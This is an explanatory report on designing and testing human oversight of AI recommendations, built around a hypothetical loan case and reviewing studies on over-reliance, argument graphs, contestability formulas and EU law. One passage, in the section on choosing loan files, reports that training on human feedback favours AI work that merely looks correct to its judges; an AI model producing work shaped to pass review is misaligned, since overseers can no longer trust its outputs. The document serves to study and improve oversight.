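If people do better when they can check, the interface should make checking easy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents that opened in the same window. The AI was wrong on half the claims. Participants could use its verdict or say the claim needed more research.

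Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The results were similar whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. Participants reported basing their decisions on the documents more often than on anything else.

People also opened the documents unusually often. In this study, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where sources were links to outside web pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Explanations reduced opening somewhat, evidently because some people accepted them as a summary. Without an explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% for the two kinds of explanation.

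Every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference they made. Participants could also avoid over-relying on the AI by choosing "do more research" every time, but they would never finish checking a claim. A loan officer can ask for another document once or twice but must eventually decide.

The researchers removed the names of the sources to avoid bias, but participants tried to guess the sources anyway. Some judged a document more credible because it contained statistics. Similarly, an unsigned note in a loan file might get more trust than it deserves because it gives exact amounts.

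### Studies with doctors

All the experiments above used members of the public. Experts know more, and might be harder to mislead.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the response of an AI system called CORA, with links to passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's response and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

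Whether the physicians changed their minds depended heavily on the citations. The table covers the cases where only CORA or only the physician was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right: physician switched to its answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

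CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the raters found a supporting citation, and on 66% of the others, so a physician who trusts well-supported answers will do well on average. But when a wrong answer appeared to have support, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The numbers in the right-hand column are small, and the physicians gave the ratings themselves. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the citations separately from the answer, but a physician already half convinced by CORA's answer may have read the passages more generously. An experiment that randomly assigned good and bad citations could separate the two explanations. In either case, expertise did not reliably protect the physicians from a wrong answer with a plausible source.

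*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* observed clinicians thinking aloud as they worked with several kinds of AI information. Some did not want AI involved at all, but many others used it at different points to interpret measurements, judge a patient's overall state, or form and evaluate a treatment plan. This variation is a reason to let experts choose what to look at, as Miller proposes, even though the members of the public in Kornowicz's study made little use of the choice.

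The people affected by a decision may also care what the AI showed the expert. In two experiments with written scenarios, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that potential patients trusted a physician's decision less if an AI had suggested a diagnosis while the physician was deciding than if it had only supplied analyses or images. Some worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician. A refused loan applicant could reasonably have the same worry about a loan officer who saw "refuse" at the top of the screen.

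### Choosing what the loan officer sees

A screen for the loan case could look like this:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Full loan | Her income covers the repayments. | She missed two payments. **Reply:** a short illness caused both, and it is over. |
| Smaller loan | Her income covers the repayments. It would leave her with some savings. | She missed two payments. **Reply:** a short illness caused both, and it is over. |

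Refusing doesn't need a row, since the case for refusing is the case against lending her either amount.

**Number of arguments.** None of these experiments compared long lists with short ones. But when Kornowicz asked participants how they made their estimates, those with AI help mentioned two or fewer of the 20 characteristics on average, while those without it mentioned about three. People don't mention everything they use, but an officer is unlikely to weigh 20 arguments. Three or four arguments for each option seems a sensible start, after merging any that make the same point. The screen should show how many arguments were left out and let the officer open them.

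A limit on how many arguments the screen shows should never separate an argument from its reply. For example, if the screen showed only the three strongest arguments and the applicant's illness came fourth, the officer would see the missed payments but not the applicant's explanation for them. The bank should also show any argument whose removal would change the recommendation, however weak it looks.

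People tend to give extra weight to what they see first. Kornowicz points out that the house-price screen showed the evidence about a low price first, which may have influenced the answers. The bank could vary which option comes first from one application to the next, and list the strongest arguments first within each option.

If the bank shows a recommendation, it could wait until the officer has read the arguments and entered a provisional decision. This should reduce over-reliance, but the officer may also make less use of good advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice used it less, even though the AI was more accurate. Waiting makes most sense when following a wrong recommendation would do more harm than rejecting a right one.

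**Links to sources.** The source passage should open beside the argument, since few people follow links to other pages. For the missed payments, the passage is the entry in the credit file, with the account holder's name, date of birth and account number. If one entry belongs to somebody else, an officer might notice the wrong date of birth next to the argument, but probably wouldn't discover the mistake from a reference that says only "credit file, page 4".

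It also helps to state exactly what each source supports. The credit file can show that the applicant missed two payments, but not that she is likely to miss another. If one citation covers the whole sentence "She missed two payments and is therefore a poor risk", the officer may take the file as proof of both claims. That could produce the same mistake as in the CORA study, where a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer made it convincing.

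### False balance

A display creates *false balance* if it makes two sides look about equally strong when one is plainly stronger. Suppose the bank discovers that both missed payments belonged to another customer. The applicant now has a sufficient income and a clean record. A system told to fill both columns might still write that she could lose her job, that interest rates could rise and that her savings are modest. With three arguments on each side, her strong application would look borderline.

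The fact-checking results of Si and colleagues suggest that showing both sides can make people less accurate. When the one-sided explanation was right, adding an argument for the wrong answer reduced accuracy from 87% to 73%. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he actually ranked fifth. Asked to argue that this was true, the model simply repeated the claim, and some participants believed it.

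GPT-3.5 sometimes answered that a claim was true when prompted for reasons it was false, and participants took this as a sign that there was no good case against the claim. A better model would probably argue convincingly for the wrong side, and readers would lose this useful clue.

The simplest remedy is to let a column stay short or empty. The screen could display a note that the system found no substantial reason to refuse the loan, with a list of the documents it searched. Without that list, the officer can't tell whether there is nothing against the applicant or the system never searched her bank statements.

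The screen should also show how strong each argument is. The method behind the house-price experiment sorts evidence into seven levels, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour", with "not significant" in the middle. Labels like these are easier to read than a score such as 0.62, and they would show the officer that a possible rise in interest rates matters much less than a sufficient income.

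Strength labels partly reveal the withheld recommendation, because an officer who sees one strong argument for approving and three insignificant ones against it can tell what the system would recommend. But hiding the strengths would mislead the officer about the case. When one side is plainly stronger, the screen should make that obvious and show the income statements next to the argument so the officer can confirm it.

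## Accepting a challenge and revising the recommendation

A loan officer checking the credit file, or an applicant reading the bank's reasons, may find that an argument is wrong. To act on the complaint, the bank has to turn it into a change to the argument graph and recalculate the recommendation. The result depends on which change the bank makes, how much weight it gives the complaint, and which formula it uses.

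### What someone can challenge

Most complaints about the loan would fit one of these types:

| What is wrong | Example | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | She made both payments on time. | Delete the argument or attack it. |
| An argument's relevance | The payments were for a disputed phone bill, which has little to do with loans. | Lower the weight of the link to the option. |
| A score | 0.8 is too high for two late payments. | Change the base score. |
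| A missing argument | A relative has offered to guarantee the loan. | Add the argument and link it to what it supports or attacks. |
| A missing option | A smaller loan would be safer. | Add the option with its own arguments. |

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website where people can make several of these changes themselves. The user types in a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and the site draws an ArgLLM graph with boxes for arguments, green lines for support and red lines for attacks. Each argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding a supporter or an attacker, and the site revises its answer after a change.

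Users can also type new information into a chat window, and the site determines which argument it supports or attacks. They can upload PDFs for the model to use when it writes the arguments. Before starting, they choose the formula, one or two layers of arguments, and up to four supporting and four attacking arguments for each argument.

The loan applicant could use this site to dispute the missed payments or add a guarantor. She could not propose a smaller loan, because the site handles one yes-or-no decision at a time. Its graphs have no link weights, so she would have to use the same slider whether she thought an argument was doubtful or irrelevant. The paper describes a prototype and reports no tests with users, so it's unclear whether people would pick the right control for their complaint.

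### What DF-QuAD guarantees

Freedman and colleagues proved that challenges to an ArgLLM can't backfire in certain ways. They call an argument *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if odd. The applicant's income is pro because its path contains no attacks, and the missed payments are con because their path contains one. A reply that attacks the missed payments is pro because its path contains two.

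DF-QuAD, the formula that ArgLLMs normally use, has two properties:

- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

Let *σ* be the claim's strength before the change and *σ′* its strength afterwards. Then *σ* ≤ *σ′* if the argument is pro, and *σ* ≥ *σ′* if it is con.

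Both inequalities allow the strength to stay the same, so these properties don't establish the claim in the paper's introduction that a change to the graph will have "a measurable effect on the output". Suppose the applicant's file also contains a bankruptcy, which the bank has entered with a score of 1. In DF-QuAD, other attackers have no effect once one has a strength of 1, so approval has a strength of 0.30 both before and after she disproves the missed payments.

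Freedman and colleagues note that the quadratic energy formula satisfies stricter versions of both properties, which require the strength to change. But the change can be tiny, and neither formula guarantees that a good challenge will reverse the recommendation.

The properties also don't guarantee that a challenge is true. A convincing lie about the missed payments would raise the strength of approval just as much as the truth. And the proof covers only graphs in which each argument has a single path to the claim. Suppose the applicant has taken a second job, which supports both the argument that she can afford the loan and the argument that she is overstretched. Raising the score of the second job could then help or hurt her.

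The guarantee applies only to changes in an existing graph. If the bank gives the language model the new information and asks it to write all the arguments again, the model may produce a new objection, which could leave the applicant worse off.

In an example of a successful challenge, Freedman and colleagues lowered the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the answer from an incorrect "false" to a correct "true". They already knew the right answer, unlike a loan officer hearing an appeal.

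### When the bank made the mistake

Suppose the applicant says that she made the missed payments on time, but the bank credited them to another customer by mistake. She sends a receipt. The officer adds her claim as an attack on the missed-payments argument and gives the claim a score of 0.7, because the receipt looks genuine but nobody has checked it yet.

Under DF-QuAD, the strength of the missed-payments argument falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24. The income argument still supports approval with a strength of 0.6. The strength of approval therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.24) = 0.68, and the recommendation changes from refusing to approving.

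A more doubtful officer might score her claim at 0.5. DF-QuAD then lowers the score for missed payments to 0.40, and approval scores 0.60. Quadratic energy lowers missed payments only to 0.64, which is still above the 0.6 for income, so approval scores 0.499. Given the same evidence and starting scores, the bank therefore approves her under DF-QuAD but refuses her under quadratic energy.

The next table adds the Euler-based formula, which is the third choice in ArgLLM-App. Approval needs a strength above 0.5.

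| How the bank enters her challenge | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0.40 | 0.481 | 0.468 |
| An attack scored at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.499 | 0.474 |
| An attack scored at 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.502 | 0.477 |
| An attack scored at 1 | 0.80 | 0.519 | 0.480 |
| The bank deletes the missed payments | 0.80 | 0.632 | 0.608 |

Her challenge succeeds under DF-QuAD if its score is above 0.25, and under quadratic energy if it is above about 0.58. It fails under the Euler-based formula even with a score of 1, because it lowers the strength of the missed-payments argument only from 0.8 to 0.72.

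So if the bank investigates and confirms its own mistake, it should delete the missed-payments argument. Under two of the three formulas, an attack would only weaken the argument, and the applicant would still be penalized for something that never happened. An attack makes more sense for a reply that doesn't dispute the fact, such as her illness, or for a factual dispute that the bank can't settle.

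The result also depends on how her claim is linked to the other arguments. If the officer, or the chat window in a system like ArgLLM-App, recorded it as support for approving the loan instead of an attack on the missed payments, a score of 0.5 would produce a tie under DF-QuAD, and the system would still recommend refusing. The claim would also stay in the graph as a reason to lend to her even if the bank later dropped the missed payments, although paying on time is not much of a reason to lend to someone who can't afford the loan.

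A bank should choose its formula before it sees the appeals. Anyone who can switch formulas during an appeal can sometimes choose who wins.

### Calculating which change would reverse the result

An applicant who sees a strength of 0.40 may not know where to begin. Some methods start from the result she wants and work backwards to a change that would produce it.

In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin and colleagues revise a recommendation by adjusting the weights on the links between arguments. Their method raises each weight in turn by a tiny amount (0.00001 in their experiments) and recalculates the result to see how sensitive it is to that link. It then changes all the weights slightly to bring the result closer to its target, keeping them between 0 and 1, and repeats the process until the result is within 0.01 of it.

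If every link in the loan graph starts with a weight of 1, the link from the missed payments has the largest effect under DF-QuAD. Lowering its weight to 0.625 would raise approval to 0.55. The researchers also show how to find the highest and lowest strengths that changing the weights can produce, and prove that every strength in between is possible. For the loan, the range is 0.10 to 0.80, so raising approval to 0.9 would require a new argument or a new score.

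In one experiment, Yin and colleagues generated 100 random graphs at each of ten sizes, from 10 to 100 arguments. The method reached the target in every graph, sometimes after restarting from a different point, and took less than 1.5 seconds on average. The targets were always the midpoint of the possible range, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for targets near either end.

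*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) changes the base scores instead. The user says how the options should rank and which arguments' scores may change, and the method searches for new scores that produce that ranking. The best answer is the one with the smallest total change. In one example, a credit application succeeds only if the argument for accepting it is stronger than the argument for rejecting it.

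In the loan example, the smallest change that would bring approval to the 0.5 threshold is raising approval's own starting score by 0.125. Lowering the score for missed payments or raising the score for income would each require a change of 0.2. The method would therefore suggest changing the one number that has no stated reason behind it. The bank can prevent this by marking the starting score as unchangeable. But it could also abuse this feature by marking the missed payments as unchangeable, which would leave the applicant with only her own income to dispute.

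Sometimes no change of this kind exists. Suppose a three-year loan and a five-year loan have the same supporters and attackers, and the bank gives the three-year loan a higher starting score. Kampik and colleagues prove that, under the three formulas in the table above, no change to the shared arguments will put the five-year loan ahead. In their experiments on random graphs, the search almost always worked when every score could change, but it sometimes failed when only some could. After a failed search, the user can't tell whether there was no answer or the program didn't find it.

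Both methods find a change that would produce the requested result, whether or not anyone has a good reason to make it. That suits film recommendations, the example Yin and colleagues use. If someone thinks a film rated 0.827 deserves 0.3, the weights should change to fit that person's taste. But a loan applicant's wish to be approved is not evidence that missed payments matter less than the bank thought. A loan officer who wanted to help a friend could use the same calculation to find the smallest adjustment that would get the loan approved.

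These methods also can't identify a missing argument, because they change only the numbers. In an appeal, they are most useful for showing the applicant which evidence to check first. If approval depends mainly on the missed payments, she should start by checking her bank statements for those two months.

### Correcting more than one case

All the changes so far affect one applicant. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* calls this *local contestability*. With *global contestability*, a correction prompted by one case can also improve the results in other cases. ArgEval, the paper's treatment-recommendation system, allows this because every patient's recommendation uses the same set of general arguments. Users can correct those arguments, the list of treatments, the facts the system extracts about a patient, or the descriptions that specify which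 facts the language model should extract.

The researchers tried this out on one patient, for whom ArgEval had ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. They made two corrections:

- They raised the scores of the arguments against the long course slightly and lowered the scores of those in its favour, which brought its strength to just under 0.5.
- They clarified the descriptions of two facts relevant to surgery, so that the language model would recognise that a tumour in the thalamus is a reason not to operate.

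They then ran all 360 invented patients again. The match rate, which is the share of treatment scores in the right range, rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, or about 251 more correct scores out of 3,240. The ranking score rose from 0.9654 to 0.9775.

This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to other cases, but weak evidence of how often one would. The researchers chose the patient, the corrections, and a version of ArgEval whose moderate results left plenty of room for improvement, and they could see the right answers. A third of the invented patients have a tumour in the thalamus, so clarifying those descriptions could fix the score for surgery in up to 120 cases. Real patients differ in more ways, and few corrections would apply to so many of them.

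The corrected system also barely beat the language model alone, which had a match rate of 0.8775. The difference is about three scores out of 3,240, although the corrected system ranked the treatments better. No doctors or other users took part, and the paper leaves user studies to future work. A stronger test would ask doctors to correct the system on randomly chosen patients, without seeing the right answers, and then measure the results on patients not used for any corrections.

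### Who may change a shared rule

A mistaken global correction also affects many people. Suppose the applicant persuades an officer that 0.8 is too high a score for two missed payments, and the officer lowers it to 0.5 for everyone. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of approval rises to 0.55 for every applicant with two missed payments and a similar income. The bank would then approve people who missed payments because they couldn't afford them, and some of those people would end up with debts they can't repay.

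Officers should be able to correct facts about an individual applicant, since this affects nobody else. The people responsible for the bank's lending policy should decide on changes to shared scores, conditions and options. Adding a narrow exception will often be better than changing a score for everyone. For example, they could add an argument that missed payments count for less if they were caused by a documented illness that has ended. Leofante and colleagues' exception for parental leave works the same way.

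Before a shared change takes effect, the bank can run its past applications through the new version and list every recommendation that would change. In a system like ArgEval, testing a new score takes little computation because the program has already extracted each applicant's details and only needs to repeat the calculation. Testing a reworded description takes more because the language model has to process the applications again.

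Somebody then has to read the cases on the list, because the bank has no repayment records for people it refused.

### Conflicting and self-serving challenges

The applicant and the bank may want to correct the same argument in opposite directions. If both use a slider, the last setting replaces the earlier one. Having each side add an argument is better because it keeps the disagreement visible.

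Suppose the bank challenges the applicant's receipt because its ledger shows the money arriving late. If the officer scores the receipt at 0.7 and the ledger at 0.6, DF-QuAD gives approval a final score of 0.512. If the officer scores both at 0.7, the final score falls to 0.484 and the system recommends refusing. With a dispute this close, the officer should find out what happened to the money instead of relying on either final score.

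ArgLLM-App doesn't yet handle this kind of dispute, since it supports one user at a time. Its developers suggest letting several people use it together in a future version.

Applicants also have an interest in the outcome. If the applicant could score her own claim, she could set it to 1 and cancel the effect of the missed payments. She should supply the argument and the evidence, and someone else should set the score. But the bank has an interest too. It could accept her argument, give it a score of 0.2, and refuse her at 0.48. Both formal properties would hold, but she would have gained almost nothing by complaining. The bank should therefore have to give a reason for the score, and she should be able to dispute that reason before someone who didn't make the original decision.

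Repetition is a problem in appeals as well. One unsupported claim of a bank error, scored at 0.2, leaves approval at 0.48. Submitting the same claim in two wordings raises approval to 0.544, which is enough for the appeal to succeed. Applicants can now ask a language model to write as many versions as they like, so the bank needs to merge objections that make the same point before it recalculates.

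### Keeping a record of changes

For each change, the bank should record the old and new versions, who made the change, the evidence for it and the cases it affects. It also needs to record which formula and language model it was using, since switching either can change a recommendation even when the arguments stay the same.

The bank will need these records when a correction turns out to be mistaken. If it discovers that a receipt was forged, it has to find every argument that relied on the receipt. *GroundWork* (2026) describes an open-source workbench in which experts and a language model build and revise a shared set of arguments, and users can trace each part of an argument to its source. With similar links, the bank could start from the forged receipt and find those arguments.

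Records also help people who never complained. Suppose the bank learns from one appeal that its system credited payments to the wrong accounts for a month. Correcting the system protects future applicants but does nothing for those already refused because of the error. The bank can identify them only if it has kept the arguments behind each refusal.

### What European law requires

Of the three rules that matter most for a loan applicant in the EU, only Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to contest the decision. It generally bans fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. AK Europa (2026) names contractual necessity and the person's explicit consent among the exceptions. When a bank relies on either of these, the applicant has the right to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

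In the example, a loan officer makes the decision, which would normally put it outside Article 22. But an officer who approves whatever the system recommends adds very little to the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. So a bank can't safely assume that an officer's signature is enough to avoid Article 22.

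The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. The existing Article 22 stays in force until those negotiations finish.

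The other two rules are in the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits and being able to override its output. It doesn't apply to lending yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that, according to the National Law Review, includes credit assessment.

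A bank that already uses such a system may have even longer to comply. Under the amended Act, the rules cover a high-risk system that was in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). It covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, so it fits the loan case better than Article 22 does.

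It is unclear whether the applicant can use the right in Article 86 today, so a careful bank would answer requests now. Article 86 is not among the postponed articles, and under the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, provisions without a separate date apply from 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027.

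### Whether an argument graph would satisfy the law

None of these articles mentions argument graphs, and a bank could probably comply without one. The bank might satisfy Article 86 with a clear letter stating that an AI system recommended refusing, that the officer agreed, and that the main reason was two missed payments on a named account.

A graph would give the bank most of the material for that letter, but it could also mislead. If the officer refused the loan because the applicant seemed evasive on the phone, the graph would list the system's reasons and omit the officer's. The bank would have to record the officer's reasons too, and disclose any part of the recommendation that came from an unexplained starting score.

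For Article 14, a graph could help an officer understand a recommendation and find grounds for overriding it. It would help little if the bank gave the officer two minutes per application or questioned every override.

Article 22 requires human intervention, which no graph can supply. A program that recalculates the applicant's score after she adds an argument on a website does not meet this requirement. Somebody at the bank has to read what she sent, look at the payment records, and have the authority to approve the loan even if the new strength is 0.499.

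## Testing whether the arguments improve oversight

A bank that shows its loan officers good arguments on a clear screen still doesn't know whether the arguments will improve their decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls human oversight effective if it makes harms less frequent and less severe. The most demanding form it describes, called synergy, reduces both the risks from the AI and the risks people add by intervening. An officer who catches one mistaken refusal but overturns three correct ones would fail that standard.

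The bank can measure this in a trial on old loan files before the system affects any applicants. It should run the faithfulness tests first, because there is little point in measuring how well officers use reasons that didn't produce the recommendation.

### Five groups to compare

| Group | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | They would have decided just as well without the system. |
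| AI alone | The officers add nothing, or make the system's decisions worse. |
| Officers with a recommendation only | The recommendation did all the work, and the reasons made no difference. |
| Officers with a recommendation and the reasons for it | Any explanation would have helped as much. |
| Officers with a recommendation and the reasons for and against it | This is the design on trial. If it beats the one-sided reasons, the opposing arguments made the difference. |

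Every officer should have the same documents and the same time limit. If the bank plans to hide the recommendation, it needs a sixth group that sees the two-sided reasons without a recommendation. Otherwise it would change two things at once, as Le and colleagues did in their house-price experiment.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the last three of these groups and two others, with 25 people in each. Participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation of a hard science or maths problem but usually couldn't solve it. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong.

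| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75% | 54% |

One-sided reasons made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, which the study could detect only because it included a group that saw answers without reasons. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided reasons really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support "only", because people who saw the full chain of thought judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides. Each percentage in the table is also based on about 100 judgments, so the fall from 54% to 47% amounts to about seven judgments and could be chance.

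### Choosing the loan files

The experimenter needs to know the right decision for each file. Repayment is a poor guide because it is unknown for applicants the bank refused, and because a sound loan can still go bad. A better standard is the decision that the bank's policy requires on the true facts. A few senior officers, given plenty of time, could settle this in advance.

Some files should contain planted errors, such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer, and others should contain mistakes the system really made. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI-written safety research, argues that AI errors may not resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to the judges. If the same is true of loan recommendations, the errors bank staff invent will be easier to catch than the real ones.

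The trial must be large if the AI rarely makes mistakes. Suppose officers catch 40% of the AI's mistakes when they see only a recommendation, and the bank hopes two-sided reasons will raise this to 55%. By a standard calculation, the bank needs about 170 mistaken recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, each group needs 1,700 decisions. If the bank picks files so that the AI is wrong half the time, each group needs only 340. Both figures are too low if the same officer makes many of the decisions, because the calculation assumes that every decision is independent.

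Raising the error rate would distort the results, though. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when 10% of the images showed one, and a smaller share when such cells were more common. Officers will probably catch a larger share of mistaken recommendations when half the files contain one than when a tenth do. The bank could compare the displays at the higher rate, then run a smaller test at the real rate to estimate how many mistakes officers would miss.

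When 10% of the images were cancerous, the majority vote of seven students missed slightly more cancerous cells than a single student did, because most students misjudged most of them. Having several officers vote on a loan helps only if each of them is more likely than not to catch the mistake.

The bank also has to decide whether to tell officers how they are doing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants did not learn which adviser to trust, and the always-wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

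Loan officers rarely find out that a refusal was mistaken. A trial that told them the correct decision after every file would make them look better at judging the system than they would be at work, so feedback should be given during training, before the trial begins.

### What to measure

Asking officers whether they trust the system won't show whether they use it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured what people did with AI advice, and identifies three approaches.

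The traditional approach infers over-reliance and under-reliance from final decisions alone, so it cannot show whether an officer who agreed with the AI checked its reasons, trusted it blindly, or already held the same view.

A newer approach, which ten of the 22 studies used, has people decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. It then looks at the cases where one side was right and the other wrong:

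- **Relative AI reliance:** when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the person switch to the right answer?
- **Relative self-reliance:** when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the person keep the right answer?

For the physicians Chanda and colleagues tested with the CORA system, these come to 110 of 171 cases (64%) and 31 of 48 (65%). Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% and 0%.

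The third approach measures whether the technology's influence made the decision better or worse. It also covers cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, such as when both were right and the person then switched to a wrong answer.

The two relative measures would be the most informative for a bank, but they require officers to decide before seeing the recommendation, and deciding first can itself reduce over-reliance. If officers will normally see the recommendation straight away, they should also do so in the trial, except on a random quarter of the files, where they decide first. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so the bank shouldn't assume that published rates apply to its staff.

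Four other measures would help:

- **Calibration.** Officers state how likely they think it is that their decision is right. The Brier score then shows whether they were less sure when they were wrong.
- **Errors located.** Officers mark the argument or document that they think is mistaken. The bank should count false alarms as well.
- **Successful corrections.** Finding an error doesn't fix it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviewers correcting errors that an AI has flagged in US food-assistance payments. Raising the reviewers' success rate from 60% to 100%, with the AI's detection unchanged, increased the number of jurisdictions that met the target from 17 to 21, or from 24 to 27 if ordinary reviews continued too. For a loan, the correction succeeds if the officer enters it properly and the final decision is right.
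- **Time.** Minutes per file matter, and so does the share of files that need a person at all. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### How the AI's error rate changes the answer

The bank should report accuracy separately for files where the AI is right and files where it is wrong, because a display can raise accuracy on one kind and lower it on the other. Its effect on overall accuracy then depends on how common each kind of file is.

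The reliance rates from the house-price experiment show how much this matters. If the AI is right with probability *p*, overall accuracy is *p* times the share of its right predictions that people agreed with, plus 1 − *p* times the share of its wrong ones that they departed from:

- Recommendation: 0.822*p* + 0.261(1 − *p*)
- Two-sided evidence: 0.756*p* + 0.467(1 − *p*)

| How often the AI is right | Recommendation | Two-sided evidence |
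|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 54% | 61% |
| 76% | 69% | 69% |
| 90% | 77% | 73% |

Two-sided evidence does better than one-sided evidence only when the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. Palod and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern, with two-sided reasons doing better than one-sided reasons until the AI's accuracy reaches about 64%.

The house-price calculation assumes that people's reliance on the AI stays the same however accurate it is, and that everyone who departed from a wrong prediction got the right answer. The first assumption is doubtful because the blood-cell results suggest that people miss more errors when errors are rare, which could shrink or widen the gap between the displays. The second fails with three price ranges, because some of those people must have picked the other wrong one. If only half of them were right, the break-even point would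 fall to about 61%. The second assumption holds automatically when the only options are to approve or refuse.

The table omits the AI alone, which at 90% accuracy beats both groups of people by more than ten percentage points. On these figures, the AI alone does better than people shown two-sided evidence once it is right more than about 66% of the time. A bank therefore can't show that its officers are useful by comparing one display with another. These results don't prove that banks should remove their officers, who know far more about loans than the participants knew about house prices.

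Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In 1,000 cases with an AI that is right 90% of the time, switching to two-sided evidence would stop people from following about 21 wrong recommendations but lead them to reject about 60 more right ones. The switch would reduce total harm if following a wrong recommendation were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The bank should set this ratio before it sees the results, and count the harm to wrongly refused applicants as well as its own losses.

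### Overseeing an AI that is usually right

Most experiments with AI advice make the AI wrong unusually often. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead made the AI right 75% of the time, and told people that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both choices before the conversation.

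| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after questioning the AI | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% |

The AI improved people's answers, but the two groups combined were still significantly less accurate than the AI alone. The four-point difference between the groups was not convincing evidence that the arguments helped, because the planned test found no significant effect of the arguments on improvement. An unplanned analysis found that people who had read both sides did better on the questions the AI got wrong. Their calibration was worse, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329. Recchia and colleagues think this is because the other group deferred confidently to an AI that was usually right. A bank that looked only at calibration could therefore reward its officers for deferring.

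The AI had answered one of each participant's four questions wrongly, for a total of 192 wrong answers. Participants reached the right answer on 72 of those questions. In 20 of these cases, the AI gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Participants therefore caught about a fifth of the AI's errors through questioning that went beyond asking for the answer. A more consistent AI would have given them fewer contradictions to find.

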